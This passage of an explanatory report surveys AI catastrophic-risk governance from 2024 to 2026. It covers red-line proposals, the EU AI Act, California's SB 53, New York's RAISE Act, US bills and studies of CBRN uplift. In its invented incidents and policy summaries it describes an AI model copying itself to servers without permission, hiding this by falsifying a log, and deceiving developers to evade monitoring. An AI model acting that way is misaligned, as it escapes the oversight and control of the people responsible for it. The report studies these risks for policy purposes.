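- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

The ministers in Seoul later named weapons, replication and deception, but left out cyberattacks and the pursuit of power. The scientists could include both because they signed as individuals, not for their governments. For the same reason, the Chinese signatures did not commit China, which did not join the Seoul text. But they showed that leading researchers in the two countries agreed about what to fear, even though their governments disagreed. The group met again in Venice in September 2024, where it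 warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and in Shanghai in July 2025, where it called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

### A call for red lines that drew none

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launched in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. The signatories said that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of human control. They urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but did not specify what any of those lines should be.

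The organisers deliberately left specific red lines out of the text. One of them explained afterwards that governments should negotiate the exact wording, and that even the core team had been unsure of it. The organiser thought some of the versions they considered would have done more harm than good, and that including any one red line might have made the whole project fail. The organisers published examples separately, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on the uncontrolled release of models able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and on systems that nobody can switch off.

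A critic replied that the examples did not help, because a red line needs a clear trigger and most of the examples had none. Models already gave some help with weapons, and governments already used AI for mass surveillance, so it was unclear whether the world had already crossed those lines. The critic added that someone could use the same method to call for a "red line" against AI that says anything inaccurate, which would be a terrible rule. In the critic's view, the signatories had asked for little more than regulation in general, and might have had very different rules in mind.

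The organiser answered that an arbitrary line can still be useful. Nuclear regulators could have made their one-in-10,000 benchmark ten times stricter or looser, but choosing a figure mattered more than which one they chose. For AI, a treaty could state the prohibition, and a technical body could define what triggers it and revise that definition as the science improved.

That is a good answer about arbitrariness, but it assumes that the risk can be measured. There was no agreed measure of how close a model is to replicating without permission, so the technical body would have had to devise one before it could set the limit. Like the governments at Bletchley, the signatories had gained broader support by leaving the hard part undefined. That is a sensible trade-off for a petition, which is meant to start a negotiation. The organiser counted about 300 media mentions of the petition.

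### Whether agreement needs a crisis

By March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues had concluded that better summits and clearer principles would not solve the problem. The United States has no reason to bind its own companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China will not open its models to inspectors. Most other countries want access to the technology and fear offending its suppliers. Companies also far outspend governments. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

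Wilkinson and colleagues argued that rapid progress might become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, which in practice means after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks. In both cases, experts had understood the danger beforehand, but governments acted only once it was visible. A sudden, highly visible shock temporarily focuses attention and weakens those who would normally veto a response. Wilkinson and colleagues cited the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

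They wanted governments to draft treaties before a crisis, with red lines already in them, and to give AI safety and security institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency. Companies would need tested ways to shut a model down, and rival governments would need private channels like the Cold War's "red phones". They expected a crisis to produce rules even without this preparation, but probably bad ones.

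Their history is persuasive about how governments behave, although a few well-known cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to good rules. It is less reassuring as a plan, because the crisis has to be bad enough to move Washington and Beijing but mild enough to leave both able to negotiate, and nobody can choose how severe it will be. Governments would also draw the wrong lesson from some crises. After a cyberattack that each side blamed on the other, they might race to build stronger models instead of agreeing to limit them.

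The advice is also hard to follow, because governments that could agree on red lines before a crisis would already have broken much of the deadlock. The proposal works better if experts write the draft and governments only need to keep it ready. The five lines from Beijing are an obvious place to start. Wilkinson and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about timing, since some governments returned to the language of safety and control as early as June 2026.

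## 2024 to 2026: laws that put numbers on catastrophe

Governments could leave "catastrophic" undefined in a declaration because it wasn't binding. Legislators had less freedom, since a company facing a fine needs to know whether a law applies to its model and what harm it has to prevent. The European Union set a threshold for the amount of computation that brings a model under its strictest rules, but none for the size of the harm, while California set thresholds for both.

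### What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

The Act's term for the gravest danger from these models is "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. A fault in a model that 300 water companies relied on might qualify, unlike a fault in one company's pumps.

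The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition is close to Bletchley's definition of frontier AI and is a weak measure of danger for the same reason. The Act gives no death toll, but its preamble lists examples of risks, including major accidents, help with weapons, disinformation, harmful bias and models that copy themselves.

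EU legislators added a compute threshold to make the rule workable. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A hypothetical model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below the threshold, but training the same model on twice as much data would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed it.

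The developer can dispute the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the company has to show, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The threshold therefore determines who has to produce the evidence, which is roughly the role Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds to have.

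The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used, which officials may estimate from the cost, time or energy that training took. The criteria also cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on capability tests, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last criteria concern the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

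These criteria partly solve the problem of small but dangerous models, which a compute threshold misses. Somebody still has to notice such a model before the Commission can designate it, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to draw attention to itself.

### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't explain how much risk may remain. That task fell to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to show it some other way. Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which names four risks that every signatory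 must assess:

- **CBRN:** making it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or making one much more destructive. Accidents count too.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

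This list is wider than the one ministers made in Seoul, which left out nuclear and radiological weapons, accidents, cyberattacks, and manipulation of anyone other than a model's overseers. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four.

For each of the four, the developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, and may add propensities or estimates of probability. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance where the next danger begins. The developer then explains why the risk at the present tier is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that users might defeat. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add protections and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.

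Suppose a developer writes three tiers for cyber offence. At the lowest, its model saves an expert some time. At the middle tier the model lets an amateur break into a copy of the water company's network in at least five attempts out of 100, and at the highest it breaks in alone. Testers find that amateurs succeed four times in 100. Without a safety margin the model would still be in the lowest tier. With one, the developer should treat it as having reached the middle tier, since a slightly better set of instructions could easily produce the fifth success. (The tiers and figures are invented.)

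The code demands more than the promises companies made in Seoul, because a regulator can ask to see the reasoning. The Act delayed the Commission's power to fine these developers until 2 August 2026, and set the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But each company still chooses where each tier begins. One signatory could start the middle tier at five successes and another at 50, and the code gives the Commission no number for choosing between them.

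### California counts the casualties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

The statute, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two harms. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the cost of damaged and lost property exceeds $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

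- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's definition covers sudden disasters, and both the size of the harm and the model's conduct matter. A model that gave bad medical advice to a million people might kill far more than 50 of them, but bad advice is not on the list and the deaths would not come from one incident. The definition excludes the disinformation that governments worried about at Bletchley for the same reasons.

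The laws also specified the size of the harm but not its probability. A risk threshold needs both, and the word "material" only excludes risks too slight to matter. One developer might consider a one-in-1,000 chance of 60 deaths material, while another might consider it negligible.

California narrows the definition further with three exclusions. It leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, which would include most military uses. It also leaves out harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks).

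The exclusion for public information is a well-designed legal test of uplift. California disregards what other foundation models already reveal, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release. For example, a company can't excuse its model's recipe for a nerve agent by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

The cyberattack clause is weaker because it covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, whereas the weapons clause covers help given to a person. The extortionist who takes over the town's water supply with a model's help, approving each step, would fall outside the definition however many people died. If the extortionist gave one instruction and left the model to do the rest, the same attack would probably fall inside it. It is hard to see why supervision should make the attack count for less when the victims are the same. SB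 1047, the vetoed bill, had covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so California's legislators knew about the problem.

### Which companies California covers

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the EU's presumption but not the Californian law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the total includes fine-tuning and other later modifications, which Heim and Koessler had advised against counting.

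The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that five to eight companies were covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

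Revenue makes more sense as a measure of which companies can afford to comply than as a measure of danger. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion on research but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

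Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced much of the text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York now defines catastrophic risk as California does. The threshold therefore fell from 100 casualties to more than 50.

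New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator can also write further rules. But New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's is in force.

Both states acted against the White House's wishes. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot overturn a state law on its own; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

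### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP by decree and added criteria for how advanced the system is and how serious its effects could be. The Act specifies no number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Officials promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

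The Korean law has a separate category, "high-impact AI", defined by use. It covers systems used in ways that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, and the listed fields include the production of drinking water. A model that ran a town's water pumps could come under these rules even if it were far too small to count as frontier AI, which would put it outside California's law.

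China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, is guidance, not law. It sorts risks into five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, but it gives no casualty figure for any grade. The dangers it names include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also describes AI that might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

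That last passage is blunter than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, from which negotiators removed the idea of systems that seek influence. China's own framework makes it less likely that China is absent from the Seoul text because it objected to such language. Beijing may have been more reluctant to promise other governments that it would act on the danger than to describe it.

| Text | Size of harm | Compute threshold | Status in December 2026 |
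|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None stated | 10²⁵ | In force; rules for these models apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None stated | 10²⁶, with other criteria | In force since January 2026 |
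| China, Framework 2.0 | None stated | None | Non-binding guidance |

### How Congress might define the danger

The United States has no federal law of this kind, although members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The proposals that define catastrophe numerically use California's figures.

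In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that its definition of catastrophic risk closely followed the state laws but dropped the words "single incident". If one fault in a widely used model killed one person in each of 60 towns over a month, a company could argue under California's law that these were 60 separate incidents, but that argument would not have mattered under the draft.

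The words reappeared seven weeks later, when the two introduced the core of the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Act keeps California's figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, along with its exclusions, but changes the list of conduct by adding cyber weapons to the CBRN weapons a model might help with. This closes the gap in California's definition, because the extortionist's supervised attack on the water company could now count.

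The FRONTIER Act may open another gap by requiring assistance "that is not publicly available" where California requires "expert-level assistance". The bill's exclusion for public information still doesn't count what other foundation models provide, but the assistance clause has no such limit. A developer might argue that help with a weapon was already publicly available because anyone could download a free model that gave it. The drafters could fix this by repeating the exclusion's wording in the assistance clause.

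The bill also tries to define how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, which no law in force does. Developers must reduce the risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $20 billion, and brings benefits worth $5 billion a year. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were 20%, because the expected loss would be $4 billion a year.

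Few people would accept a one-in-five chance of catastrophe every year on those terms. The test adds up gains and losses regardless of who benefits and who is harmed, so a company's profits and its customers' convenience can offset the deaths of people who never used the model. It also favours the most useful models, which are often the most capable and so the most dangerous. Nuclear regulators and aviation authorities set limits on accidents partly to avoid such trade-offs. However, a limit that ignores benefits could block a model that would save far more lives than it endangered. The bill also at least requires somebody to state the probability of catastrophe.

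Developers would have to publish their own risk thresholds. The largest, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, would also undergo assessments by independent organisations licensed by the government. A Commerce Department official would review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This helps keep small companies outside the rules as computing gets cheaper, but the official could not lower the threshold when better training methods require it.

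The House referred this version to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the revised bill with two newer proposals on 4 December and judged it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim thought this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that failed federal safety standards. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's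 models gain capabilities.

The public case for these two bills has concentrated on who may stop a model. Hashim and colleagues give no casualty figure for either bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, says the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but gives no number. Leaving the standard to officials lets them respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee, but it also makes the quality of the decision depend on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned of a similar proposal that a government check before release is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools.

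Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Because the bill defines the danger by a system's traits, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had been or would be harmed. This makes it closer to the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 than to California's law. Reason objected in its headline that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. This is the usual difficulty with bans based on traits, which have to exclude the models people already use but still cover the ones the drafters fear.

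None of these bills has become law. All three that Hashim and colleagues compared would leave stronger state laws in place. That is a reversal from June, when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the discussion draft could override several such laws.

### Three invented incidents

The definitions would differ more in practice than they do on paper. Three hypothetical incidents, each involving a model large enough for all the laws to apply, illustrate the differences.

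The extortionist, supervising the model throughout, cuts off the town's water, and 40 hospital patients die, but nobody else is seriously injured. This falls below California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the extortionist's supervision also excludes it from the law's list of conduct. Had the model acted alone, the 40 deaths and another 11 serious injuries would have met the threshold.

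A company might have to report an attack even if it killed too few people to count as catastrophic. California treats harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as a critical safety incident. Catastrophic risk depends on what could foreseeably happen, and an attack that killed 40 people might easily have killed 400, so a regulator could argue that the risk was catastrophic although the outcome was not. A single death is also enough in California if it results from loss of control of the model. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, including any in which the model directly or indirectly led to a death.

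Suppose a model that maintains a payment network installs a faulty update. Shops can't take cards for two days and lose $2 billion in sales, but nobody is hurt. The loss is twice California's threshold, but the incident almost certainly falls outside the definition, because an honest mistake is not a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from control.

If the model had attacked the network on its own, the conduct would qualify, and the dispute would be over whether the shops' losses count. California counts damage to or loss of property, and it is doubtful that lost sales are property. An earlier draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, which would have given the shops a better case. In the EU, a serious incident includes serious harm to property and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical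 infrastructure. A two-day network outage may not meet either description, although the wider definition of systemic risk, which refers to the EU market, clearly covers the danger.

During routine work, a model copies itself to rented servers without permission. Three days later, engineers find the copy, which has harmed no one, and delete it.

The ministers in Seoul named this behaviour as a possible severe risk. California and New York require a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and California applies the same condition to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes another reporting clause, shared by both states, for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The clause applies only if the deception happens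 outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report the copy if the model hid it by falsifying a log, but not if the model made it openly while nobody was watching.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a report in either case, because it lists loss of control as a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, pointed out this change. Signatories to the EU code must report a model's theft of its own weights within five days.

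| Incident | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths in a supervised attack | Below the casualty figure and outside the listed conduct | Below the casualty figure | Serious incident |
| $2 billion outage from a mistake | Outside the listed conduct | Outside the listed conduct | Systemic risk, but perhaps not a serious incident |
| Self-copying without harm | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose | Reportable | Reportable under the code |

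The last incident, a harmless escape, is the most important because it is the only one from which a regulator could learn in time. Officials will investigate 40 deaths regardless of what the statute requires, but a harmless escape may be the only warning before a harmful one. In December 2026, a company in California can often choose not to report it.

### Where the figures come from

California's figures changed while SB 53 was before the legislature. The vetoed SB 1047 had referred to "mass casualties", without a number, and to $500 million in damage. An earlier Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 gave thresholds of more than 100 people and more than $1 billion. By September 2025, an Assembly committee analysis of the amended bill gave the number of people as 50. The statute contains no explanation for the original number or the change.

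New York adopted the figure of 50 because California had. This is a respectable reason, since companies can then run one set of assessments for both states, but it doesn't explain why California chose 50. The federal drafters also adopted the figure, and it is now close to an American standard, although nobody has publicly justified it.

A rough calculation suggests that the definition's casualty and dollar thresholds are similar in scale. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it evaluates safety measures. At that rate, preventing 50 deaths is worth $650 million and preventing 100 is worth $1.3 billion, so $1 billion falls between the values for the two death tolls that California considered. There is no sign that legislators made this calculation, and they also counted serious injuries, which the department values at less than deaths.

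Thresholds elsewhere differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Level 5 on the British risk register begins at 1,000 deaths, about 20 times California's minimum, because it helps ministers decide which emergencies could overwhelm the country. Chinese rules on workplace accidents set the top grade at 30 deaths, and the grade determines how senior an investigation must be. Bostrom and Cirkovic set their threshold in the millions of deaths because they were interested in setbacks to all of humanity. California's law mostly requires companies to document and report information, so a low threshold adds little burden. A law that applied only to risks of a million deaths would have let companies ignore many smaller disasters.

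The EU's definition of systemic risk shows why it has no figure. The definition includes damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and nobody has a convincing way to calculate how many lost votes or unfair refusals equal 50 deaths.

The same figure can have a very different effect in another part of a law. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that officials would have to persuade a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety campaigners protested that this would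 make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Their objection is sound, though the main problem is proving the harm beforehand, not the number 50. Almost anyone would agree that a government should be able to stop a model that is about to kill 51 people. But in the water company calculation, an assessor could be wrong by a factor of ten about each of three quantities, and a judge could fairly ask why the court should believe the higher estimate. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the bill, the wording that would have overridden state laws.

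Legislators have explained their compute thresholds better. The Commission said in 2023 that 10²⁵ FLOP would capture the most advanced models of the time, which it took to be GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. In an analysis published by the California Legislature, SB 53's author defended 10²⁶ by arguing that companies training such models spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so the law would reach only well-resourced developers at the frontier. These are reasons for choosing certain companies, but they don't connect the amount of computation to a chance of killing 50 people. Illinois legislators have admitted as much in a frontier AI bill, which includes a finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

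## 2025 to 2026: biological and chemical weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, because test scores had risen so far that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop CBRN weapons. Anthropic had no proof that the model could help anyone make a weapon. Of the dangers named since Bletchley, this was the first for which a leading developer said that a model might have reached the company's own threshold. Researchers have since found good evidence that models help people with written tasks, and much weaker evidence that they help in a laboratory.

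### What advice can and cannot supply

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, divides an attack with a biological or chemical weapon into stages that include obtaining materials, production, delivery and getting past defences. A model can help with the knowledge each stage requires, by gathering scattered research or suggesting why an attempt failed. It can't supply restricted ingredients or an equipped laboratory, and it is a poor substitute for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists usually learn by working beside someone who has it.

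Every stage has to succeed, so the hardest one limits the overall chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that an amateur has a 40% chance of drawing up a sound plan, 30% of getting the materials, 5% of managing the laboratory work and 50% of delivering the result. The overall chance of success is 0.3%. A model that made the plan perfect would raise it to 0.75%, while one that raised the laboratory figure to 20% would raise it to 1.2%. Help in the laboratory could increase the danger most, and it is also the most expensive kind of help to study.

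Officials and developers distinguish novices from experts because a model could help the two groups do different things. They worry that a model could help novices make known agents. Millions of people have some scientific training and very few specialise in dangerous pathogens, so this would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Experts have less to gain from help with known agents, so the greater worry is that a model could help them make a novel one, for which doctors might have no vaccine or treatment.

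Anthropic's two thresholds follow this division. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar pair, "High" for helping novices create known threats and "Critical" for helping experts create novel ones.

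"Novice" means different things in different studies. Gupta and colleagues required participants in the biology part of their study to have passed at least one relevant college course but not to have finished a biology degree. Anthropic's example for its lower threshold is someone with an undergraduate science degree. A researcher who tests only beginners could find no uplift even if graduates would gain a good deal.

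### How testers measure uplift

The easiest method is to ask the model questions. On a set of virology questions that include images, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026, while human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic uses such tests as warning signs because they measure how well a model answers questions, not what a person could do with the answers. It plans to retire another automated test because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

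Researchers can measure uplift more directly by testing people who use the models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A model's own score therefore overstates what a typical novice can achieve with it, although a user who learned to ask better questions might close the gap.

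In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how useful the model is. For Mythos 5.1, they rated uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. When three chemists differ that much, the result depends heavily on whom the company invites. Gupta and colleagues argue that red-teaming can reveal a dangerous ability but can't establish whether non-experts in general would gain from it, because nobody attempts the same task without the model.

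RAND ran an early randomised trial comparing attack planning with and without AI models. Starting in the summer of 2023, 15 teams planned biological attacks on paper, and RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues published a larger study in July 2026, in which participants planned an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used an ordinary search engine, another had a model from the start, and a third planned without a model and then revised the plan with one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

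Some plans written with a model contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which the ministers in Seoul had left off their list. Expert-quality instructions add little if people with a search engine can produce a plan nearly as good. The study's weakness is that nobody had to carry out a plan, so graders could only estimate whether it would work.

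### The laboratory trial of 2025

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spend up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers taught them safety and gave them four hours of training in using AI, but taught them no biology and left them to work out the procedures themselves.

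Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly given access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the funding, but the funders had no authority over the design.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that models would roughly double that share. A panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected a similar increase.

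| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by the panel | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without models and four with them. Participants with models did better at growing cells, one of the core tasks (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. This makes sense if the hard part is handling equipment and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which a video shows better than text. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, and novices didn't know enough to notice.

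Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

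The 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues proposed would have allowed both the 13.5-point gain in growing cells and a tripling of the success rate on the core tasks, from 6.6% to about 20%.

### Why it does not settle the matter

The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that even if models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

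The study also tested models that are now old. Most participants' sessions used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the final weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and an attacker with months to practise might use the model better. Specialised biology tools and more helpful software could also increase the effect.

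Success in the trial was also easier than it would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. The results therefore do not show how many novices could make a weapon or how much a 2026 model would help them.

The later evidence comes from written work. In April 2026, Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote a virology protocol, a set of instructions for laboratory work. Those using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 with only the internet. This is a clear improvement within a few months, but people who write better protocols may not succeed in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of a 2026 model on the scale of the one in Cambridge.

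### From a precaution to a routine

Developers could not wait for such a trial. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. Following Anthropic's example, it applied the safeguards for its "High" biological and chemical threshold, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

In both cases the company applied the safeguards unless testers could show that the model was safe without them, rather than waiting for proof that it was dangerous. Some delegates at Bletchley had wanted governments to adopt this presumption, but the companies adopted it for themselves, and only for safeguards that let them keep selling the model.

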